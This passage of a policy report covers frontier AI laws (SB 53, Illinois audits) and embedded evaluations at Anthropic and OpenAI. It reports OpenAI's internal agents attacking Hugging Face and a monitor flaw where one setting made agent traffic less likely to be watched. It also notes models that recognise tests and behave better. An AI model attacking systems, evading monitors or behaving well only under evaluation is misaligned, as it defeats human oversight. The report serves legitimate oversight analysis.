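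Some observers were sceptical of OpenAI's motives. A Business Insider journalist suggested that the company benefits from saying that its unreleased models are frighteningly good at hacking and then taking credit for slowing them down. Calvin was amused by OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 but welcomed the request, because many policymakers still don't expect a model to be dangerous before its release. The proposal addresses a real gap, whatever OpenAI's motives.

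In December, state senator Josh Becker introduced a more ambitious bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Bonta as a sponsor. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) says it would apply to the five fastest-moving developers, which Becker did not name. They would have to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they devote to safety and how much to making models more capable, and independent evaluators would check the reports. The state would cap the share of computing power that a company can devote to AI that builds better AI. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

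KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a wider package that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* had argued that California needed to respond to AI that automates AI research and to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Becker's bill would depart from SB 53 by having the state set a limit, where SB 53 leaves every threshold to the developer. But the developer would still classify its own work. Suppose a company spends 30% of its computing power on AI agents that do research, and a third of that research is on making models follow instructions more reliably. The company could call that third safety work and report

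30% × 2/3 = 20%

as self-improvement. An evaluator might disagree, since a model that follows instructions better is also a better researcher. The limit would be only as strict as these classifications, so the independent check matters at least as much as the percentage. Becker said that the cost of that check was still undecided.

### How much can one year show?

The Hugging Face incident establishes that a gap exists, because it shows that a developer can lose control of its models for days without, in the state's view, having to report it to anyone. This single case doesn't show how often this happens, or whether frameworks prevented worse incidents.

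The record also doesn't support a ranking of the companies. OpenAI has the longest list of known failures, but it has also faced the most investigation and has published much about what went wrong. A competitor that monitored its agents less carefully would have fewer incidents to disclose. This is the same problem as with the two retailers and their suppliers, and it could mislead investors and legislators in the same way.

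It is also too early to say whether SB 53 has changed conduct. The largest developers wrote frameworks before the law existed, and their models became much more capable during its first year, so incidents could rise even if the law was helping. Developers changed their documents for several reasons, including competition and the EU's rules.

Bonta's lawsuit may produce better evidence than the reports have. If the case gets past its early stages, both sides can demand internal records, which could show whether the staff who decided on 27 June to let the tests continue consulted the company's framework.

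## Can outside checks on frontier developers avoid the failures of earlier audits?

Outside checks have so far avoided only some of the failures of earlier audits. Outside evaluators have found faults in developers' safeguards and shown that one public claim was less certain than it sounded. But developers still choose their own assessors and usually have a say in what the assessors publish. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require audits. The auditors will check whether a developer followed the law and its own framework, but they won't have to test whether its models are safe.

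### What the Illinois auditor will check

The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. These rules would stop a developer from buying a particular result. The ordinary conflict of interest remains, because a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else the next year, as a garment factory can.

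The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the act, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. That section requires developers to write and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, summarise risks from internal use and avoid false statements. The law firm Cooley describes the audit as covering the whole act, which is too broad. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is in a different section, so the auditor would consider it only through any commitments about incidents in the developer's framework.

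In the earlier example, a company decided that its model was below the biology threshold because 40% fewer serious mistakes did not amount to "substantial" help for novices. An Illinois auditor could confirm that the company ran the trial, that the right people approved the conclusion and that the published summary matched the records. The audit clause doesn't require the auditor to run a test or to ask whether 40% should count as substantial.

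The audited section bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to consider whether the company had reasonable grounds for stating that its model was below the threshold. A determined auditor could examine the trial data and how well the company designed the trial, while a lenient one could accept management's explanation. The act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards exist yet for judging a biology trial of an AI model, so the depth of the audit may depend on which auditor the company picks.

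Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the state has no explicit right to the unredacted report. But the act exempts unredacted reports the state holds from public records requests, so the legislature apparently expected the state to obtain some.

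A bad report brings no penalty by itself, but breaking the framework or skipping the audit can bring a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The attorney general could build a case from the auditor's list of deviations. Cooley warns clients about this risk, which gives developers another reason to prefer an auditor who words criticism gently.

### Other legal routes to an outside check

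A summer 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits of large developers from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill that September.

Unlike Illinois's audit, the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have outsiders evaluate the model itself. It calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The signatory finds the evaluators and would normally bear the cost, since the Code provides no common fund. If it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody, it can proceed without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. The signatory includes the results in its report to the AI Office, which can ask follow-up questions. The Code does not require anyone to repeat the evaluators'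 tests.

The two checks would complement each other. An EU evaluator might find that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, and an Illinois auditor might find that the developer ignored its own rule about how to respond. A developer that operates in both places will need both checks, though nothing requires the two assessors to share their findings.

Neither law specifies much about who is qualified to be an auditor. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) note that Illinois has no licence, register or disciplinary board for these auditors. They run an AI assurance company and would benefit from a new profession, but they are right that these are missing. They think accounting firms know how to audit a company against a written standard but would have to build expertise in frontier models. Specialised AI evaluators,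 they say, have that expertise but mostly test models and don't certify compliance. They add that many evaluators have research relationships with developers, which they say the act forbids. However, the act forbids financial interests, so it may allow a research partnership that involves no money or shares.

Federal proposals differ on whether outside auditors should need a licence. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper. A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating, which Politico published in October 2026, would let evaluators work without a licence. Licensing could exclude auditors who are incompetent or beholden to developers, but it could also keep out small research groups that find faults a licensed firm would miss. The outcome also matters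 in Illinois, where developers will be able to comply with state law by following a federal law if the state considers the federal requirements, including those for audits, at least equivalent to its own.

### Evaluators in Anthropic's offices

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a nearly finished model over the internet, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out much earlier in their development. Apollo Research, a lab that studies deception by AI models, wants to do the embedded evaluations itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

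In an embedded assessment, evaluators normally work in the developer's offices and have access to its systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues date the first to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. For example, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made it much less likely to monitor that agent. METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have had little chance of spotting this.

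In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators permanently. Under the arrangement with METR described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR publishes its results and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. METR's policy has been to accept free access and computing credits from AI companies but no payment.

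The first major report under these terms appeared three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

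That is a legitimate reason, since details of how to speed up AI research could speed up the race between companies. Still, METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion, and no other outsider can see it. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A buyer who received a clean certificate for the Ali Enterprises factory got no such warning about the limits of the audit.

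Redactions don't have to be this extensive. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models, and METR reported no important redactions beyond those it noted in the text. The report was about whether agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Information about the speed of research is worth more to competitors, which may explain the difference in redactions.

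Outside access has led to corrections. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed less certainty in a confidential version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

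Anthropic's public statement was true on that indicator by a margin of 0.03. A ban on false statements would probably not have helped, and someone who read only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was.

An earlier review had a similar effect. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research was "very low". METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. A good auditor makes this kind of correction, though Anthropic had chosen to ask for the review.

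Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. One of them is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, and that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Gujarat's central fund for pollution auditors is a working example of such funding.

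### OpenAI's narrower agreements

After the Hugging Face incident, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days in OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents had done. METR had worked at OpenAI before. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

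OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has a defined task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information and for delays in publication.

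Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

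Transluce can examine at least one internal model, which OpenAI has not released, but the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about such models. This gap is important because the models that attacked Hugging Face were internal. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. If the committee does nothing about a serious finding on an unreleased model, the public may never learn of it.

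Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI restricts what it can report from conversations with employees. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training rewards models for subverting their developer's controls. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) bar Apollo from publishing what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but employees often know about problems before anyone writes them down.

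By early December, Apollo was saying publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models would work against people or whether safeguards would detect it if they did.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. He welcomes the agreements as a whole because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged in September. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

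### The arrangements side by side

| | Illinois audit (from 2028) | EU Code of Practice | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | METR's donors | Transluce, with computing and workspace from OpenAI |
| What the assessor may see | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit | What it needs to test the model | Roughly what an employee can see | A few models, selected tests and records |
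| Standard | The act and the developer's own framework | Model tests for systemic risks | METR's own judgement of the risk | Transluce's own judgement of OpenAI's tests |
| Who controls publication | Developer, within the act's limits on redaction | Developer, which reports to the AI Office | METR, after redactions | Transluce, after redactions and without results on unreleased models |
| After a bad finding | Attorney general can seek penalties for a breach | Commission can investigate and fine | No outside authority has to act | The board's safety committee may step in |

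The legal checks carry stronger consequences, while the voluntary ones at Anthropic and OpenAI let assessors apply their own standard. A developer could combine the two by hiring the same kind of evaluator for its Illinois audit that it already hosts in its offices. But it could also choose an accounting firm that only reads the framework and checks meeting minutes.

### How much assurance should an audit give?

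Malackowski and Malackowski want comparable results from different auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole organisation, including how it uses unreleased models and makes safety decisions.

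Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best of current practice, as the starting point for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 2 requires auditors to have more access to confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

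These levels serve the same purpose as limited and reasonable assurance in accounting. Illinois doesn't specify a level, so a report could satisfy the act whether the auditor relied on the developer's documents or tested the developer's claims. Judging by the published terms, METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to level 2 than Transluce's pilot at OpenAI does, although Brundage and colleagues wrote before either project began.

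*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes that audit findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A yearly report could be out of date within weeks if the developer changes its model or its monitoring. RINA's certificate for Ali Enterprises had a similar weakness. Several people who wrote the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they know the practical obstacles but would also gain work from more auditing.

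In 2025 Aidan Homewood and co-authors proposed a more modest check, a compliance review in which an outsider assesses whether a developer is following its own safety framework. They described minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ in who does the review, what evidence it uses and how much the public learns. Illinois's audit is essentially a compulsory compliance review. Checking compliance is easier to do well than judging safety, but it requires a clear framework. A reviewer of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to interpret the disputed clause before deciding whether the company had followed it.

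Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous embedded assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators should be able to see whatever comparable employees can, and a developer that refuses a request should explain why. Serious unresolved concerns should go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes fairly close to this model, but OpenAI's fixed-term pilots do not.

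One option for reducing a developer's legal risk is an exit clause that could allow the developer to withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. This would undo much of the benefit of outside evaluation. The public would see mostly the reports that developers found acceptable, and a missing report could mean either a bad result or an ordinary disagreement about terms.

### Would anyone catch a lenient evaluator?

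Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly after plants could no longer choose them and engineers began repeating some of the auditors' readings. Under the Bangladesh Accord, brands paid for the inspections, but unions had an equal say in running them. No frontier developer has given up control over who audits it in either of these ways.

Few people have the skills to evaluate a frontier model, so a regulator could not yet draw auditors at random from a large pool. It could still assign developers to a handful of qualified organisations and rotate the assignments. Scarcity also gives the evaluators some bargaining power. A garment factory could switch auditors without anyone noticing, but if Anthropic dismissed METR after a harsh report, it would struggle to find an equally credible replacement, and journalists would ask why.

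The shortage of qualified people is a bigger problem for checking the evaluators themselves, since most of those able to repeat METR's work belong to the same small group. Brundage and colleagues suggest creating a nonprofit that would oversee auditors under government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation. American accounting firms have had such an overseer since the scandals of the early 2000s.

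In one respect AI tests are easier to check than factories. Waste water changes between two visits, but a developer can save a model and let a second team run the same test on exactly the same version. Suppose a developer reports 200 test results in a year, 10 of them are wrong, and a second team repeats a random 20%. The chance that it catches at least one of the wrong results is about

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

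With only two wrong results, the chance of detection falls to 36%, so a single crucial error could easily get through. The second team should therefore always repeat the tests on which a release depends and choose the other tests to repeat at random. Repeating a badly chosen test doesn't make it a better one, and a model that recognises when someone is testing it may behave well for both teams.

Developers also object that giving evaluators deep access endangers their secrets. Charnock and colleagues answer that working on site can be safer than testing over the internet, because the company controls the room and the computers. European bank inspectors work in lockable offices at the bank, and experts in American patent cases read a rival's source code on that rival's own machines. The need for secrecy is therefore a weak argument against giving evaluators access, though a better one against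 publishing what they find. Even then, a public authority could receive the full report in confidence. Illinois has already written the public records exemption for this and would only need to add a duty to submit the report.

A third reply is that evaluators need little supervision because they have to protect their reputations. Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo have little to offer besides credibility, and they have been open about their limits. METR disclosed Anthropic's redactions, and Apollo criticised OpenAI's restrictions during its pilot. Factory auditors rarely did anything similar.

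But an evaluator that takes no fee still has something to lose. In the earlier inequality, d × V > c × L, its V is the value of continued access, which it needs for its research and standing. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't be a real check because Anthropic can revoke all its authority. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

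METR's staff found weaknesses that Anthropic had missed, so Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR's presence is meaningless. The harder problem is the chance that someone discovers a false pass, c. RINA and TÜV Rheinland also had reputations to protect, but the public didn't learn how little their audits had covered until after a factory fire and a building collapse.

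## How far does the comparison between supply chains and frontier AI hold?

The comparison holds well for what companies write about themselves, because frontier AI laws give developers much the same task and the same reasons to be vague. Supervision should be easier for frontier AI than for supply chains because there are so few developers. Results are harder to measure because catastrophes that haven't happened can't be counted. AI also changes faster than supply chains do, and its possible victims are harder to identify.

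### Who has made the comparison?

Few writers apply lessons from due diligence law directly to AI. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) comes closest, though it is about AI systems in general and was written before any frontier AI law existed. The investor Kai-Fu Lee had suggested that AI audits might work better than regulation, as he thought environmental, social and governance audits did. Raji and colleagues saw those audits as a warning. They argued that the audits cover such a broad subject that a certificate can become "cheap talk", and that auditing a large technology platform can be as complex as auditing a supply chain for human rights abuse.

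Other writers ask whether due diligence laws cover AI companies' own suppliers. In *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, Johnston (2025) examined more than a dozen enacted and pending laws with two examples in mind, low-paid workers in Kenya who processed violent text for OpenAI and mines that produce metals for computer chips. Some of the laws apply, but Johnston found serious gaps and concluded that AI companies weren't meeting the duties they already had. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) suggests that the French and German laws could improve monitoring of such work, perhaps with some adaptation.

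The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, applied the due diligence cycle to AI in its voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* of February 2026. Its main additions are on consulting affected people and providing remedy, which other AI frameworks cover less fully. Petterson reports in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that trade unions and campaign groups welcomed the guidance but objected that it doesn't address specific risks. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) had already included steps from the UN Guiding Principles in advice on catastrophic AI risk.

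All of this work borrows the due diligence procedure, but hardly anyone seems to have used the record of the older laws to predict how well frontier AI frameworks will work.

### Distance from the harm

Most supply chain abuse happens in another company's factory, but a frontier developer trains and tests its own model and can delay its release. Two common failures of supply chain laws therefore matter less for frontier AI. Most companies reported that they didn't know where their minerals came from, which a developer can't plausibly say about its model. A developer also can't abandon its own model the way electronics companies stopped buying from Congolese mines. The American mine safety rule is a closer precedent, although government inspectors wrote the citations under that rule, while developers write their own test results.

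A developer's closeness to the danger also strengthens its conflict of interest. A clothing brand that finds a locked fire exit can usually buy its shirts elsewhere, but a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model may have to hold back its main product while competitors release theirs. The developer's self-assessment should therefore be better informed than the brand's but may not be more candid.

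Some of the distance between company and harm remains, because criminals may misuse the model far from the developer's offices. They can also switch models. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below SB 53's computing threshold. Yet US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models. If stricter safeguards lead criminals to switch to models the law doesn't cover, the covered developers' reports will improve more than public safety does. British companies' carbon reports had the same flaw when emissions moved to foreign suppliers.

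### A handful of companies

Germany had 38 people supervising about 5,200 companies in the summer of 2026. With the same staff, a regulator could assign almost four people to each of ten frontier developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that the law can keep track of so few companies without a large increase in state capacity.

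AI specialists cost more than most inspectors, but the total would still be small. If California employed 40 of them at $500,000 each, including equipment and offices, it would spend $20 million a year, or $2 million for each of ten developers. Even for a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, a fee of that size would be 0.4% of yearly revenue.

A small industry has disadvantages too. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as the companies SB 53 mainly affects, and attributes California's choice of a disclosure law partly to their political influence. Experts also move between the same few employers. The Carnegie study by Ziosi and colleagues lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic, an adviser who has joined OpenAI and another contributor who now works for the state office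 that receives SB 53's reports. These moves don't show that the study is biased, but a regulator would have trouble hiring people with no ties to the companies.

The list of covered companies can also go out of date faster than in due diligence law, where the thresholds count employees or revenue. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that developers have often halved the computing power needed for a given ability every 16 months. After four years, a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 operations today would need only

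10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations

and would fall well below SB 53's threshold. Progress has probably been faster than that recently, so the state may need to change its threshold sooner.

### Harm that nobody can count

An inspector can see a locked exit and compare a payslip with the minimum wage, but the finding may not reach anyone. Auditors told Human Rights Watch that clients had asked them to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in separate emails. If the inspection is thorough and the report honest, though, the parties can usually agree on what happened.

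Honest experts disagree much more about catastrophic AI risk than about harms in supply chains. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the working group report behind SB 53, found that some experts expected society-wide harm within months and others thought it was decades away. They now disagree less about cyberattacks, because models have exploited unknown software flaws and broken into other organisations' systems, but there is no such record for an AI-assisted pandemic.

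A clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. If a developer has a yearly probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in n developer-years is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a thousand, a regulator would need a clean record long enough that

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3,000.

With ten developers, that would take 300 years, even if the models and the risk never changed. Researchers could detect a fall in mine injuries because miners get hurt every year. For frontier AI, researchers will have to study substitutes, such as near misses and failed safeguards.

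Tests of those substitutes can also mislead. Bommasani and colleagues report that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. A model may then behave better during the test, much as a factory might unlock its exits on audit day, but the model's test results may mislead its developer as well as the auditor.

Testers can also measure the wrong thing. According to Raji and colleagues, the US standards institute tested face recognition software for years without comparing its accuracy across demographic groups. After outside researchers exposed the problem, the institute found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. An official test would therefore not replace independent researchers who can choose their own questions.

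### Models change faster than courts rule

Audits of AI developers can go out of date quickly, so Brundage and colleagues suggest combining thorough periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents and automated monitoring of whatever changes constantly. Due diligence already has a basis for this approach, since the UN Guiding Principles call for companies to reassess their risks when conditions change, but its yearly reports fit the approach badly.

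Lawsuits are even slower, but they can still be useful. The ruling against La Poste came too late to improve the plan it concerned, yet other companies can now read what a risk map must show. A ruling on what a frontier AI framework must contain would similarly apply to later models, though it would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model next week.

### Victims who don't exist yet

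Workers in a supply chain can sue if they are injured, at least in principle, and unions and campaign groups can speak for them before anyone is hurt. The future victims of an AI catastrophe don't know who they are, so they can't form a union or send a formal notice. Shoppers can stop buying a brand's shirts, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole.

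The difference is smaller in practice. Only six workers have won damages under the French law, and in both fields someone else usually has to act for the victims. A French-style court order would suit frontier AI better than damages, but the American state laws have no such procedure. BIICL's *The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* notes a similar gap in Europe. The directive requires companies to consult people they may affect, but the AI Act doesn't, and a company covered by both might argue that following the AI Act is enough.

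### Does disclosure lead to better rules?

Defenders of SB 53 respond to the finding that disclosure laws often produce boilerplate by arguing that disclosure is a way to gather evidence for later rules. Bommasani and colleagues point to tobacco companies, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the harm. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Earlier disclosure and independent checks might have brought better rules sooner. Bommasani and colleagues don't accuse AI companies of the same motives, and they write that "transparency alone is insufficient".

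Ziosi and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They consider SB 53 a first step that should make the next law better.

Critics doubt that the next law will come. Stanford Law School's commentary argues that disclosure rules would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster but would have given the appearance of oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 would not require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk it found in a model already on sale. The developer's own framework might require it. The group also fears that if Congress copied the law, amending it could take years. The history of tobacco regulation supports this fear, because weak federal rules overrode states' attempts at stronger ones.

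*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) discusses the related concern that disclosure duties can be easy to adopt but give consumers no protection they can act on. Even Reason Foundation, which likes SB 53 because it is narrow, worries that the quarterly risk summaries will become a formality. It adds that such a failure could push legislators towards heavier regulation.

Due diligence laws give some support to each side. Poor results in an outside benchmark strengthened the case for binding laws in Europe. But the UK has not added penalties to its Modern Slavery Act in more than a decade, even though an official review proposed them. In California, a state senator introduced a much stricter bill within 15 months of SB 53's signing, so there is little sign yet that SB 53 has delayed stricter legislation.

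But it hasn't produced much of the evidence. The most revealing facts of 2026 came from Hugging Face, which noticed the attack on its systems, and from the attorney general's investigation. Legislators had made this more likely with amendments that, according to a California State Assembly analysis, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Singer and Phillips-Robins warned at the time that governments would learn less as a result. A law meant to provide early evidence ought to require reports of near misses as well.

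From 2027 the state will publish anonymised summaries of the incident reports. Anonymising works well with hundreds of companies, but with about ten, a summary detailed enough to be useful may also reveal which developer it describes.

### Are aviation, nuclear power or finance better comparisons?

They are better models for designing a stricter law. In aviation the regulator sets the acceptable risk, which SB 53 leaves to the developer. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, give the American limit as less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one plane. Nobody can test that directly. Engineers instead break an accident into smaller failures that they can measure. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

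10^−5 × 10^−5 = 10^−10, or one in ten billion.

Campos and colleagues want AI developers to use similar methods and state a limit on risk, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They say a regulator would ideally set this limit. Multiplying safeguards' failure probabilities is less reliable for AI because the safeguards may not fail independently. An attacker who finds a way to trick one filter will try it on the next.

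A nuclear plant needs a licence before it can operate, and government inspectors work on site. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) argues that nuclear power is a poor comparison for AI because reactor technology changes slowly. That is a good reason not to copy the industry's detailed technical rules, but a weaker reason not to have on-site inspectors, who can follow changes as they happen.

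AI Frontiers prefers finance as a model for fast-moving risks, and recommends cybersecurity for dealing with attackers and environmental risk assessment for harm that falls on outsiders. Banks make one person responsible for each type of risk and have both internal and external auditors. Finance also has mandatory accounting standards and public oversight of auditors, which social audits lack. But the audited company still pays its auditor, and the energy trader Enron and the payments company Wirecard passed audits for years before they collapsed.

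Due diligence law remains a better guide than aviation or nuclear regulation to how AI developers will respond to current laws. Under both the French law and SB 53, companies write the plans by which others judge them, whereas airlines and reactor operators can't set their own safety limits.

### Which lessons transfer?

A lesson from supply chains should transfer to frontier AI if whatever caused the original result is also present there. The direction of an effect may then carry over, but its size won't. For example, the 11% fall in mine injuries can't be used to estimate how much a published framework reduces the risk from a model.

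| Lesson from the older laws | Does it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Companies cover the required topics in vague terms | Yes | Developers also write their own documents, and a precise promise is easier to break |
| A low number of reported problems may mean that the company didn't look | Yes | The developer runs most of the tests and decides what to disclose |
| Auditors are more honest when the company can't choose them | In part | The conflict of interest is the same, but there are too few qualified evaluators to assign them at random |
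| Overstretched regulators end up checking paperwork | In part | A regulator could examine ten developers closely, if it had the experts and the right to inspect |
| Customers and investors can push companies to improve | In part | They may punish a known failure, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people |
| Courts can make companies fill gaps in their plans | In part | A ruling could improve later frameworks but would come too late for a particular model |
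| Damages can compensate victims | Not for the worst cases | The harm could exceed everything the developer owns |
| Companies drop risky suppliers instead of helping them improve | No | The main risk comes from the developer's own model |
| Researchers can judge a law by counting the harm | No | Catastrophes are too rare, and one would be too many |
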